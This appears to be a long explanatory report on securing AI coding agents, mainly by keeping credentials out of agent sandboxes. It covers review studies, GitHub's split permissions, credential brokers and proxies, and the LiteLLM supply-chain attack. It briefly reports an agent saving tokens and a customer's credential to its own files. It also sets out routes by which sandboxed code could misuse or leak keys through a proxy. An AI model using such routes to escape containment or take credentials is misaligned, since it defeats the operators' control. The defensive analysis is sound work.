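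Cuadron and Gupta measured how much outside verification helps agents on longer jobs. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. Agents working alone completed 51 percent of the chains on average. Completion rose to 59 percent when agents that failed hidden tests were told only that verification had failed and given one chance to repair their code, although the repairs also broke more features that had been working. In further tests with two models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. The hidden tests came from the projects' human developers, so tests written by an agent might help less.

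### A second agent as reviewer

The evidence for a separate reviewer is weaker. In the study by Cuadron and Gupta, each of the ten models judged 1,090 faulty and 1,090 correct implementations, and could write and run tests before deciding. They were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the faulty code, while the three OpenAI models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. The faults were probably harder than average to find, because the agents that made them had already submitted the code as finished.

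*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found during review or after the merge. The best review agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The task is easier than deciding whether to accept a change, and the benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so an agent can flag four harmless lines and still succeed if its fifth comment identifies the bug.

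Adding reviewers may not be the best use of money. On the same benchmark, using several agents improved detection by 4.7 percent at 5.55 times the cost. Prompting a single agent to explore the code improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and cost 10 percent more. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025), a reviewer that looked only at correctness scored 75.9 percent on 99 code samples, while four specialised reviewers together scored 72.4 percent.

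Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean and produced by one Claude model. The model did not review the work significantly better in a new session than in the session that produced it. This is compatible with the testing studies, because a new session can hide the code from a test writer, whereas a reviewer has to read it.

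One review by the same model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by the same model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song could not check the records of the same-model reviews against the model's original output.

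*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people tend to approve agent-written code without real scrutiny. It proposes that an independent agent review the code and that people step in only when an agent is uncertain or a change exceeds a set level of risk. People may well review such code poorly, but an agent that confidently accepts most faulty code will seldom ask for help, so the risk limit would have to trigger most human reviews.

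These experiments measured how many errors each method found, which has little bearing on the third premise, about the right to publish. None of them compared a single environment with the full arrangement of separate permissions and a separate merge job.

### GitHub's separation of proposing and writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a deployed design based on that third premise. It uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, to run agents on tasks such as correcting documentation or adding tests. By default, everything in an Actions job shares the same files and secrets. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent may try to misuse this access, and describes how the design divides the work into stages.

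1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to the project. A firewall limits its egress, and the keys for the model and for outside tools stay in other containers.
2. To open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that records the request, and nothing in the project changes yet. The agent receives an identifier, which shows only that the request is in the queue.
3. After the agent exits, fixed checks go through the queue. They reject types of operation that the workflow's author has not allowed, enforce a limit on the number of operations, and remove secrets and unwanted content such as links.
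4. A separate job with the necessary write permission carries out the remaining requests.

According to GitHub, even an agent entirely under an attacker's control cannot modify the project directly. It can still propose a harmful change. The checks look at the type, number and text of the requests, so they would let the faulty timeout through. The records are better protected because they are made outside the agent's container, where the firewall logs network traffic, a proxy logs exchanges with the model, and a gateway logs tool calls. GitHub's article gives no figures on how often the checks have stopped a harmful request.

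GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists merging as a separate, experimental operation that is limited by default to one merge per run and goes ahead only after policy checks pass. A project can therefore let a workflow merge code automatically, and the project's settings determine whether anyone reviews the code first. If those settings require neither a review nor a test report for the commit being merged, the agent's lack of write access does little to protect the main branch, because a separate job will merge what the agent proposes.

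The job that writes to the project can receive its credential after the agent has exited. But the agent needs its model and tools throughout the run, so another component has to hold the keys outside the agent's container and make authenticated requests for it.

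## Using a credential without possessing it

A program possesses a credential if it can read or copy the value, and uses one if another system accepts a request because of it. A program normally has to possess a bearer credential to use it, because it has to read the token to send it. A credential broker lets an agent use a key it cannot read, either by adding the key to a request that has already left the sandbox or by carrying out the request itself. The containers that hold the keys for GitHub's agents are an example.

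### What the agent should not acquire

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim as letting an agent cause the operations a user authorizes without acquiring reusable authority. Reusable authority is the ability to cause more than one operation at a service, either by possessing authority-bearing material or through anything derived from it that the service accepts. Material is authority-bearing if possessing it, or something derived from it, is enough to perform operations at the service under the authority of whoever registered the material. A password qualifies, and so does the cookie a website issues in exchange for the password. A broker that guarded the password but passed the cookie to the agent would therefore not meet the aim.

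The definition also depends on what counts as the agent. Yu and colleagues include every component that the model's output can steer, such as the program that runs the model, the programs that call its tools, and any memory the model can read. The agent therefore possesses any key held in one of these components, even if the key never appears in a prompt.

### Where copies end up

A credential that enters an agent's environment can spread to several places, and some of them outlast the task.

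| Place | How a credential gets there | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A developer writes it in a settings file, or a login tool saves it | Any program with access to the file |
| Environment variables (named settings that a program receives when it starts) | The operator sets them for the sandbox | The program and, usually, every program it launches |
| Process memory | A program loads it to build a request | That program, and sometimes others running as the same user |
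| The model's context | A user pastes it into a chat, or a tool result contains it | The model and the company that hosts it |
| Logs | A program prints a request or an error message | Anyone with access to the logs |
| Saved memory | The agent makes a note for later | Later sessions, possibly with other users |

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many frameworks guide developers to store keys as unencrypted environment variables. An audit of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* (2026) found credentials in shell startup files, in project settings, and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

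*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Among the vulnerabilities that came from careless code, 73.5 percent were lines that printed a credential, usually for debugging. In an ordinary program, such a line would show the key in the developer's own terminal, but with an agent the key also reaches the model's context and the session log, because tool output goes into both. Credentials that developers had removed from 107 projects survived in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

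Keeping a key away from the model works better than teaching the model to be careful with it. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents would give credentials to sites that had no right to them, and every model did so in some cases. When the task told the agent to log in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2 percent of cases and refused 6.6 percent of legitimate requests. Without that instruction, it leaked them in 1.8 percent of cases but refused 88.3 percent of legitimate requests. A broker avoids this trade-off because it compares the destination with a fixed list.

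### One request through a broker

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for agents that run in sandboxes on a user's computer. Suppose an agent needs a mapping service at `api.example.com`, which expects a key in the `X-Api-Key` header, a labelled line at the start of a web request.

1. The user stores the key outside the sandbox, in the operating system's password store, and specifies the address and header it is for. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable `API_KEY` contains a placeholder, which begins with `sbx-cs-` and ends in random characters.
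2. The agent's program puts the placeholder in the header, as it would a real key, and sends the request.
3. The request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its network traffic. The proxy checks whether the network rules allow the address and whether the key belongs to it.
4. The connection uses HTTPS, which encrypts everything between the program and the website, so the proxy has to intercept it. It presents its own certificate for `api.example.com`, and the program accepts this because the sandbox's settings tell it to trust certificates from the proxy. The proxy can then decrypt the request, and it opens a second encrypted connection to the real website.
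5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request on.
6. When the reply arrives, the proxy searches it for the key, masks any copy it recognizes, and passes the rest to the sandbox.

The placeholder is a handle because the mapping service would reject it if anyone sent it there directly. Cloudflare's sandboxes and the research system *Airlock* (2026) also keep real credentials outside the execution environment and add them to outgoing requests.

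Interception creates a new secret to protect, because anyone with the proxy's signing key could impersonate websites to programs that trust it. Cloudflare (2026) therefore creates a separate, temporary certificate authority (an issuer of certificates) for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box*, an open-source sandbox (Ghosh, 2026), also limits each sandbox's authority to the addresses that have a credential attached.

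Where a proxy replaces a placeholder also matters. Docker's August documentation described a proxy that replaced a custom placeholder anywhere in a request, so an agent that wrote the placeholder into a document on the same service could have published the real key there. By December, the proxy replaced it only in chosen headers. If the placeholder appears elsewhere in the request, Docker's proxy now sends it unchanged, whereas Tracekit Box blocks the request and records the attempt.

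For services that Docker supports directly, such as GitHub and the main model providers, the proxy adds the credential to matching requests whatever the environment variable contains. A downloaded script in the sandbox can therefore send a request to GitHub without even the placeholder, and the proxy will authenticate it. The same GitHub token works for several addresses, including the one for gists, which are text snippets that GitHub users can publish.

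### Handles for a single request

Azure SRE Agent's handles are much narrower. Command-line tools such as `git` ask for authentication in the usual way and receive a handle instead of a token. According to Microsoft, the egress proxy exchanges a handle for a short-lived credential only if the request satisfies four limits:

- The handle belongs to the tool call now under way, such as one `git push`, which uploads commits, and not to the rest of the session.
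- The request goes to the approved destination. A handle for one repository does not work for another, or for a public gist.
- The request performs the approved operation. Permission to push one branch does not include permission to administer the repository.
- Nobody has used the handle before.

The proxy then adds the credential to the outgoing request, so it never enters the sandbox's files, environment or memory. In June, Microsoft's *security overview* of the same product described a separate service that gave tokens to individual tool processes on demand. Other tool calls could not see those tokens, but a process that received one possessed it while running. With the handles, the process no longer possesses the credential. Microsoft has not published tests of the handles. Checking the operation must be harder than checking an address, since the proxy has to work out what the request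 would do.

The numbers in the following comparison are invented. Suppose a GitHub credential allows five kinds of operation on each of 40 repositories, which makes 200 combinations, and the service accepts 1,000 requests an hour. Suppose also that a thief copies the credential, or its stand-in, as soon as it comes into use.

| What the thief copied | Who can use the copy | Combinations within reach | For how long | Most requests possible |
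|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key valid for 90 days | Anyone | 200 | 90 days | 2,160,000 |
| A token valid for one hour | Anyone | 200 | 1 hour | 1,000 |
| A placeholder for an eight-hour session | Code in that sandbox | 200 | 8 hours | 8,000 |
| A one-use handle | Code in that sandbox | 1 | One tool call, say 20 seconds | 1 |

A copied placeholder or handle is useless to an outsider. The placeholder is very useful to code inside the sandbox because the proxy keeps accepting it all day, which makes it more useful than the one-hour token if that token cannot be renewed. The handle is of little use to that code, and only if its request reaches the proxy before the legitimate one. The last column counts opportunities rather than harm, and a single push to the wrong branch could do more damage than thousands of reads.

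### A signature for one operation

A proxy can limit a request to one operation without any proof that the user wanted that operation. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) adds that proof. If Maya's agent has to pay a supplier, the protocol works roughly like this.

1. The agent proposes an operation *o*, which specifies the payment, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies. The broker adds a random value *r* that works once and expires within minutes.
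2. Maya's phone shows her the operation. If she approves, her passkey, a private key that never leaves her device, signs the value

   β = H(L ‖ r ‖ H(o))

   where H is a hash function, L is a fixed label and ‖ joins the parts together.
3. The phone also derives a key that unlocks the broker's store of credentials, and sends it to the broker with the signature, encrypted so that the agent cannot read it.
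4. The broker checks that *r* is unused and that the permission has not expired. It then computes β again from the operation it received and checks Maya's signature. If anyone has changed the amount or the supplier since she approved it, β is different and the check fails.
5. The broker unlocks the payment credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

The unlocking key comes from Maya's device, so a thief who copied the broker's storage could not read the credentials in it. A thief who controlled the broker during the payment could read them, so Yu and colleagues suggest running the broker in specially protected hardware. They also point out that the broker will carry out a harmful operation if Maya approves it.

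Yu and colleagues used published documentation to rate four existing secret managers and proxies, and found that none tied a user's approval to one specific operation. They used their own criteria and did not include Azure's handles in the comparison.

In the paper's benchmark, a request through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct request with a bearer token. The SUDP figure excludes the time Maya needs to read and approve a payment, which is the main delay. To reduce it, she can sign a standing grant, for instance to read her inbox, that permits any number of uses until it expires. The agent still lacks reusable authority in the paper's sense, because it holds nothing that the mail service would accept. However, an attacker who controlled the agent could read the whole inbox through the broker.

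### Why CapSeal runs the command itself

SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote machine and run commands on it. The user's computer holds a private key and proves this to the remote machine by signing data from the connection. A helper program can hold the key and produce signatures for other programs. Docker can connect this helper to a sandbox, where programs can request signatures but cannot read the key.

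The agent doesn't possess the key in this arrangement, but the signature covers only the login, not the commands that follow. Any program in the sandbox that can reach the helper may be able to log in to every machine that accepts the key and is reachable under the network rules, and then do whatever the account permits. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) rejects this design because restrictions on a lent signing service are difficult to enforce. Its broker opens the SSH connection and runs the command itself.

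An agent using CapSeal first requests a capability for a particular secret, remote machine, user and type of command. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle tied to its current session. Each use of the handle must include a sequence number, a one-time value and the time, so the broker can reject repeated messages. The broker compares the command with an approved template, limits the number of arguments and the size of the output, and confirms the remote machine's identity by checking its public key. The output is then returned to the agent.

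For web requests, CapSeal's broker checks the method, address, size and headers, and can also check that the body has an approved structure. An ordinary proxy that adds a key to everything sent to an address allows far more requests. But tools that expect normal SSH need changes to work with CapSeal, and someone has to write a template for each kind of command.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the secret directly to the agent.

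| Rate | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Key leakage, web requests | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key leakage, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use, web requests and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fall in leakage from 1.000 to 0.000 mainly confirms the design. The tests used scripts with fixed prompts and ran against local servers. A system that holds a key will reveal it every time it follows a script asking for it, and removing the key from the system makes that impossible. The result is not an estimate of how often a real agent would leak a key.

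For SSH, where CapSeal differs most from other brokers, the test found no improvement because the baselines leaked nothing either. The test also doesn't show whether CapSeal's checks prevent misuse, since no system made an unauthorised request, including the baselines with no broker.

The timing results are more useful and show that CapSeal, like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, added negligible delay. The median added delay was 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 milliseconds for an SSH command on a connection that was already open.

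### A test of a working vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a product already in use, on 27 September. The product stores each credential in a connector, a record that pairs it with one web address. Code in the sandbox receives the connector's name, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that address.

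The team wrote down its predictions for 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 were correct. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code that sent it had no credential. The team found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations, or in the request as the code had prepared it. Requests to OpenAI's service failed for lack of authentication, even with the GitHub connector attached.

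This is better evidence than CapSeal's leakage test because the team looked for the secret inside a real product. The team also tested a request that had to succeed alongside others that had to fail. If every request had failed, the reason might have been that the sandbox had no network access.

The study is small, and all its authors work for the company that makes the vault. One of the two connectors worked. The other, for an economic data service called FRED, failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. The key stayed safe, but the agent could not do its job, and an operator might be tempted to paste the key into the sandbox.

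Kenney and colleagues also did not test whether an agent could misuse the GitHub credential on GitHub, and by their own rough scoring the vault does little about connectors with too many rights. They did not test token renewal or redirects, in which a website sends a program to another address.

The team also sent requests to three services that return a copy of whatever they receive, and no credential appeared in the replies. None of the credentials belonged to these services, so the vault was not supposed to add any. The checks show that the vault kept credentials away from other sites, but not what it does when the site a credential belongs to repeats it in a reply.

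### Tokens that come with a refresh token

A short-lived token offers little protection if its refresh token is in the sandbox too, so a broker can keep the refresh token outside. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes how the proxy for LangChain's sandboxes does this. When the agent contacts a service that needs a token, the proxy requests one from a program the operator runs, which uses the refresh token if necessary. The proxy adds the new token to the agent's request and keeps the token for a set time. If the operator's program fails or returns something malformed, the proxy rejects the agent's request instead of sending it without a token.

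New logins are harder to handle. When an agent signs in to a service from inside the sandbox, the service's reply contains tokens that the broker does not yet hold. For supported agents, Docker's proxy can recognise this exchange, keep the tokens and give the sandbox placeholders. It rejects unencrypted exchanges. But Docker warned in August that the substitution did not work for third-party agents, and that a login inside the sandbox would leave the real token there.

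Microsoft's agent did much the same when its GitHub token expired, saving new tokens in its own files. Microsoft now issues and renews credentials outside the sandbox. A broker can't protect a credential it has no record of, so the network rules must also stop the agent from completing a login the broker doesn't recognise.

### Secrets in the reply

Some services repeat a request's headers in error messages, which can send the real key back to the agent. The broker can search the reply for the key it inserted and mask it, but the key may come back in a different form. Docker's proxy searches for the original key and three common encodings of it. According to Docker, the search can miss a key that a service has split across several fields, and it does not cover WebSocket messages, which carry a continuous exchange over one connection. Masking can also make a reply unreadable to the agent's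 program.

Tracekit Box avoids some of these cases by refusing WebSocket connections and partial replies from any service that has a credential attached, and by asking those services not to compress their replies. Masking was still difficult to get right. Ghosh used fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, and found nine faults across the system, all since fixed. Three could have let all or part of a secret through in a reply, and another could have sent the real credential to the wrong site. Ghosh has not yet tested the system with a capable agent trying to escape it. The faults found so far are a reason to treat masking as a backup, and to attach credentials only to services that are unlikely to repeat them in a reply.

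A reply may also contain a secret that the broker has never held. A command that lists a database's settings can return its password, and a repository can contain a key that somebody left there by mistake, as with the customer's credential that Microsoft's agent saved to memory. The broker can't search for a value it doesn't know, so it has to recognise these secrets by their appearance. Many services put a recognisable prefix on their keys, but an ordinary password has no such pattern.

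Microsoft is testing a filter that removes recognised secrets from a tool's output. The filter has to run before the model reads the output, because a secret in the model's context can spread to summaries and other agents. In August the filter was still an internal pilot, with no published figures on how many secrets it catches or how often it removes harmless text.

### Software that rejects interception

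Some programs accept only a specific certificate or key for a website, which is called certificate pinning. This protects users from impostors but also makes the program reject the broker's certificate. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, describes pinning as common among phone apps. Browsers usually make an exception for certificates that the computer's owner has installed, but other programs may not, as *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) notes about its own intercepting proxy.

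The operator can exempt such a program from interception, but then the proxy cannot insert a credential or inspect the reply. This is acceptable if the program doesn't need a credential. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only the connections that need one, because decrypting every connection would break more programs.

If the program needs a credential, the broker can carry out the whole operation itself, as CapSeal does with SSH. This also works for services that require a signature computed from a secret key, since a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. The broker needs separate code for each such operation. If that code doesn't exist, the operator may have to give the program a real token, but can at least make it short-lived and limited in scope.

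*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes replacing bearer secrets. Each agent would prove its identity with a key held in hardware, which it could use but not export, so there would be no token to steal or insert. Any program allowed to request signatures could still use the key to log in, as with the SSH helper, so the proposal adds limits signed by a person and approval for individual actions. It builds on existing standards such as OAuth, but services would have to adopt it. Until they do, most agents will need bearer credentials and somewhere outside the sandbox to keep them.

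## Where credentials are held relative to the control plane

People who agree that a credential should stay out of the sandbox often say it belongs in the control plane, but they use that term in two ways. Microsoft uses it for the harness alone, the program that calls the model, and lists fetching credentials among the harness's jobs. In the wider sense, the control plane includes all the parts that govern the agent, including the harness and any broker that carries out tool calls. Two companies could therefore both keep their keys "in the control plane" when only one of them gives the keys to the harness.

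### Seven places to keep a credential

| Where the credential is | Who can read it | What one compromise exposes |
|---|---|---|
| In the sandbox | Any code running there, and the model if a command prints it | Copies of every credential in that sandbox |
| In the harness | The harness, its extensions and its operators | Copies of the credentials for every session the harness serves |
| In a sidecar, a helper container beside the agent's own | The sidecar and the administrators of the machines | Copies of one agent's credentials if the sidecar falls, or only their use if the agent's container falls |
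| In a separate vault behind a proxy | The vault, the proxy and their operators | Every credential the proxy can fetch if the proxy falls, or only the use of one session's credentials if the sandbox or harness falls |
| Bundled with a resource, such as one repository | The program that sets up the resource, and code in the sandbox if the set-up leaves a copy there | Access to that resource, or to more if the token is broader |
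| Inside the customer's own network | The customer's systems and staff | No copies if the company running the harness falls, though an attacker there may be able to use the customer's tools |
| In protected hardware | Nobody for a signing key, but a program has to read a bearer token to send it | Use of the key for as long as the attacker controls the device |

A company can combine these placements, for example by running a vault in its own network. Hardware is the hardest to use with today's agents because most of them still need bearer tokens, and hardware can only protect the memory of the program that sends the token.

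### Anthropic's Managed Agents

In Anthropic's first hosted agents, model-written code ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic points out that a thief could use those tokens to read a customer's data and also to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic was reluctant to depend on the obvious fix, narrower tokens, because choosing a safe scope means guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and such guesses go out of date as models improve.

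Anthropic's Managed Agents design, published in April 2026, separates the harness, the sandbox and the session log, and keeps credentials for outside tools in a vault. Suppose Maya's agent has to look up an invoice in an accounting service and then run a script on it.

1. The harness reads the session log and calls Claude. No sandbox exists yet.
2. Claude asks for the accounting tool, which Maya's company has connected through MCP. The request goes to a dedicated proxy together with a token associated with the session.
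3. The proxy uses the session's token to find the accounting credential in the vault. It calls the service with the credential and returns the result. The harness never receives the credential.
4. Claude asks to run the script. The harness now has a container set up from a standard recipe, sends it the tool's name and input, and gets back a string of text.
5. The harness writes these events to the session log. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container.

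Because the harness treats a sandbox like any other tool, an agent can use several sandboxes or pass one to another agent. If a sandbox held credentials, the agent receiving it would get them too.

Anthropic gave more detail about the vault in June. The vault protects each credential with envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the credential and a second key encrypts that key. To get a credential, a component must also present a signed request token.

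The credentials are therefore outside the control plane in Microsoft's sense and inside it in the wider sense, since the proxy routes tool calls. An attacker who controlled the harness could probably still use the session's token to have the proxy make calls on Maya's behalf, but could not take the accounting credential and use it after the session.

The redesign also made the agents start responding sooner. The median time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response, fell by about 60 percent, and the 95th percentile fell by more than 90 percent. Previously, every session had to wait while a container started, copied the repository and fetched pending events, even if Claude never ran a command.

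These figures measure speed, not security. Starting containers later would presumably have produced most of the speedup wherever Anthropic kept the credentials. Anthropic has not published the waits in seconds, the delay the proxy adds to a tool call, or the results of any attack on the vault. The figures do counter the practical objection that an agent spread over several machines must be slower to respond.

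### The token in the Git remote

Git bypasses the MCP proxy in this design. According to the April article, Anthropic uses a repository's access token to copy the repository while setting up the sandbox, then configures the local Git remote to use the token. Claude can then push and pull code from inside the sandbox without handling the token. The design's stated aim is to make tokens unreachable from the sandbox where Claude's code runs.

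Whether the Git arrangement meets that aim depends on what "wires" means. A remote is the saved address of a project's shared copy, which Git normally keeps in a settings file in the project's folder. The address can include a token. If Anthropic saved the token there, Claude would never need to look at it, but any program in the sandbox could read it. A malicious package could then send it to any outside address the network rules allowed.

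The remote could instead lead to a proxy that adds the token after the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's June article fits this reading better, because it lists GitHub repository tokens among the vault credentials that a proxy decrypts on demand. Anthropic may have changed the arrangement between the two articles, or the April wording may have been imprecise. An operator can check by looking at the repository's settings from inside a running sandbox.

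Under either reading, code in the sandbox can push to the repository, but only a copied token would keep working after the sandbox closes. Preventing a harmful push requires a control at the repository. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that the version-control system deny agents the right to push to protected branches, so that the restriction holds even if an agent gets around its command policy.

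Bundling a token with one repository limits the damage from theft if the token only grants access to that repository. A token for someone's whole GitHub account would still grant access to the whole account after Anthropic attached it to a single project.

### A key that the agent's code may read

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes two keys for its own service. The developer's application keeps the first, which can start and read agent sessions, run models and, if the developer chooses, manage vaults. The executor, the program that runs tool calls in the sandbox, receives the second, called the environment key. OpenAI accepts that this key will be readable in the sandbox and limits it to connecting an environment to the service.

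OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read the environment key. A thief might be able to connect a false environment with it, but could not start sessions or open a vault. The application key is far more valuable, especially if it can manage vaults, because whoever steals it may be able to change which credentials the agents use.

Anthropic's doubts about narrow tokens apply less to a key like this. OpenAI controls both the key and the service that accepts it, and the key has one use, so it is fairly easy to list what a thief could do with it. A token that can write to a repository is harder to assess, because code written with it may later run somewhere with more access. For other companies' services, OpenAI too avoids relying on narrow scopes, and advises developers to route requests through a broker outside the sandbox where possible.

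A key stored in a vault may still be used outside it. OpenAI points out that a secret from a secrets manager is exposed to the agent's code as soon as somebody injects it into the environment. A company could truthfully report that it keeps all its keys in a vault while every agent run copies them into environment variables. The table's second column therefore has to cover a credential's whole life, including its use.

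### Sandboxes inside the customer's network

When the harness ran in the same container as the sandbox, a customer who wanted Claude to work on private systems had to either connect its network to Anthropic's or run the harness itself. Moving the harness out of the container made it possible for the customer to run the sandbox while Anthropic ran the harness. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had released self-hosted sandboxes as a public beta and MCP tunnels as a research preview.

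In a self-hosted sandbox, Anthropic still runs the harness, but commands run and files stay on the customer's machines. A tunnel connects Claude to MCP servers inside a private network through a small gateway that the customer runs. The gateway makes only outbound connections, so the customer does not have to allow incoming ones. The credentials for an internal database can stay with the server that uses them.

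According to VentureBeat, Anthropic separates its harness from the customer's tools, which existing approaches, including OpenAI's, did not do. OpenAI now appears to make much the same separation, since its executor runs in the developer's environment and connects to OpenAI's service.

Where a sandbox is hosted affects which company could read a secret, but not whether the agent's code can. If the customer puts a database password in an environment variable, a downloaded script can read it as easily on the customer's own server as in Anthropic's cloud. On the customer's server, the script may also be closer to valuable systems, so the customer has to restrict what the sandbox can contact inside the network as well as outside it.

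Tool output still has to reach the harness, because Claude can't continue without it. A command that prints a password would therefore send the password from the customer's network to Anthropic, where it would enter the session log. VentureBeat suggests that customers start with the sandboxes and test that boundary before trying the tunnels.

### A sidecar for each agent

*Caging the Agents*, published in March 2026, proposes a sidecar for each of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Each agent's container has no keys. The agent sends its model requests to a local address, where the sidecar adds the key and forwards them to Anthropic. The sidecar also holds the agent's credentials for GitHub, Google's cloud and a project-management service, and it limits the rate, destination and size of requests.

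Each sidecar holds only the credentials its own agent needs, so a breach of one sidecar should not expose the credentials in the others, unless several agents share a key. As with Docker's proxy, though, a downloaded script running in the agent's container could presumably send requests through the sidecar, which would add the key to them.

The automated audit that found credentials in so many of the agents' files took place on 11 March.

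| Severity | Finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| High | One machine's shell startup file exported 12 credentials | Fixed |
| High | On two machines, any user could read the file with all the agent's stored credentials (two findings) | Fixed |
| High | A third machine's startup file exported a key for Amazon's model service | Fixed |
| Medium | Two machines had settings files in their workspaces, at least one of which contained tokens (four findings) | Open |

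The company fixed the four high-severity problems the day it found them, and six of the nine machines had nothing worse than low-severity findings. However, the repair saved backups of the startup files it edited, which may still contain the old keys. That would matter unless somebody also replaced the keys.

The paper's claim that the sidecar eliminates this whole class of exposure rests on the sidecar's design, since no audit compared the machines before and after the change. The audit examined the older virtual machines, and the paper lists the sidecar as part of the system the company was still migrating to.

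Tools that protect credentials often end up with broad access themselves. The auditor was an AI agent with a login to all nine machines, and the paper calls it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company recorded its actions in a log that the agent could not change.

### Should the harness have the credentials?

Microsoft and Anthropic both keep credentials away from model-written code, but Anthropic also keeps them from the harness. Microsoft runs the harness in a trusted runtime that the microVM holding model-written code cannot reach. It forbids the microVM from possessing credentials but sets no equally strict rule for the runtime.

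The argument for Anthropic's stricter arrangement has four premises:

1. A component cannot leak a credential it never receives.
2. A harness is a likely place for a leak.
3. A harness can do its work without the credentials.
4. A separate broker is safer than the harness, or loses less when it fails.

The first premise holds for copying credentials but not for using them. Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to whatever an agent requests "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", and someone who controls the harness can keep sending it instructions throughout the session. Withholding the credentials still ensures that this access ends with the session and lets the broker refuse or record each request.

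There are reasons to believe the second premise, though little data. A harness processes text from strangers and writes nearly all of it to a log. It also changes often. Anthropic added a feature to its harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached its context limit, and the feature became useless with Claude Opus 4.5. Code that changes with every model gets less time for careful review. But a harness on its own machine is much harder to attack than one that shares a disk with model-written code, so a company that has already made Microsoft's split gains less from the second step than from the first.

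Managed Agents shows that the third premise holds for outside tools. It can also hold for the model's own key, since GitHub's agent workflows keep that key in a separate container.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a broker that serves many agents holds their secrets in one place. Thakker writes that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose 50 sandboxes each hold four different credentials, 200 in all. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker breaks into a particular sandbox during a year, and *q* the chance that an attacker breaks into a broker holding all 200. The expected number of stolen credentials is

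- without a broker: 50 × 4 × *p* = 200*p*
- with a broker: 200 × *q* = 200*q*

The broker has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is smaller than *p*, so it only has to be safer than a single sandbox, however many sandboxes there are. If *p* is 10 percent and *q* is 2 percent, the expected loss falls from 20 credentials to 4. But a breach of the broker exposes all 200 at once, and a company that could recover from losing four credentials might not recover from losing all of them.

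Without a broker, the theft of all 200 credentials is unlikely only if attackers have to break into the sandboxes one at a time. If every sandbox installs the same malicious package, attackers can steal them all at once.

### LiteLLM in March

Two attacks in 2026 on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and AI models, are relevant to the worry about concentrating credentials in one place. A company can give the gateway its keys for every model provider and have its applications call the gateway instead of the providers. The company behind LiteLLM describes its gateways as one control plane for access, credentials, spending and audit data.

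According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), the first attack began when a criminal group called TeamPCP published a compromised version of Trivy, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, and the attackers stole the tokens that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. On 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

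PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the two and a half hours before PyPI withdrew the versions, although LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM's installations took whatever version was newest. The stolen publishing tokens were long-lived, and PyPI now recommends short-lived ones.

The malware collected environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from the machines that installed it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that users of the official gateway image were not affected because the image specified exact package versions. The security firm Hudson Rock later obtained an archive of 433,909 stolen files. It traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, cautioned that its own similar count showed exposure,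 not confirmed break-ins at those companies.

The March attack is poor evidence against brokers, because most of the traced files came from build machines, where secrets were stored in the same environment as newly downloaded code. A broker would have kept many of those secrets off the machines. The attack also shows that one malicious package can steal credentials from thousands of separate environments within hours, so spreading credentials out protects them less than it appears to.

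### LiteLLM in October

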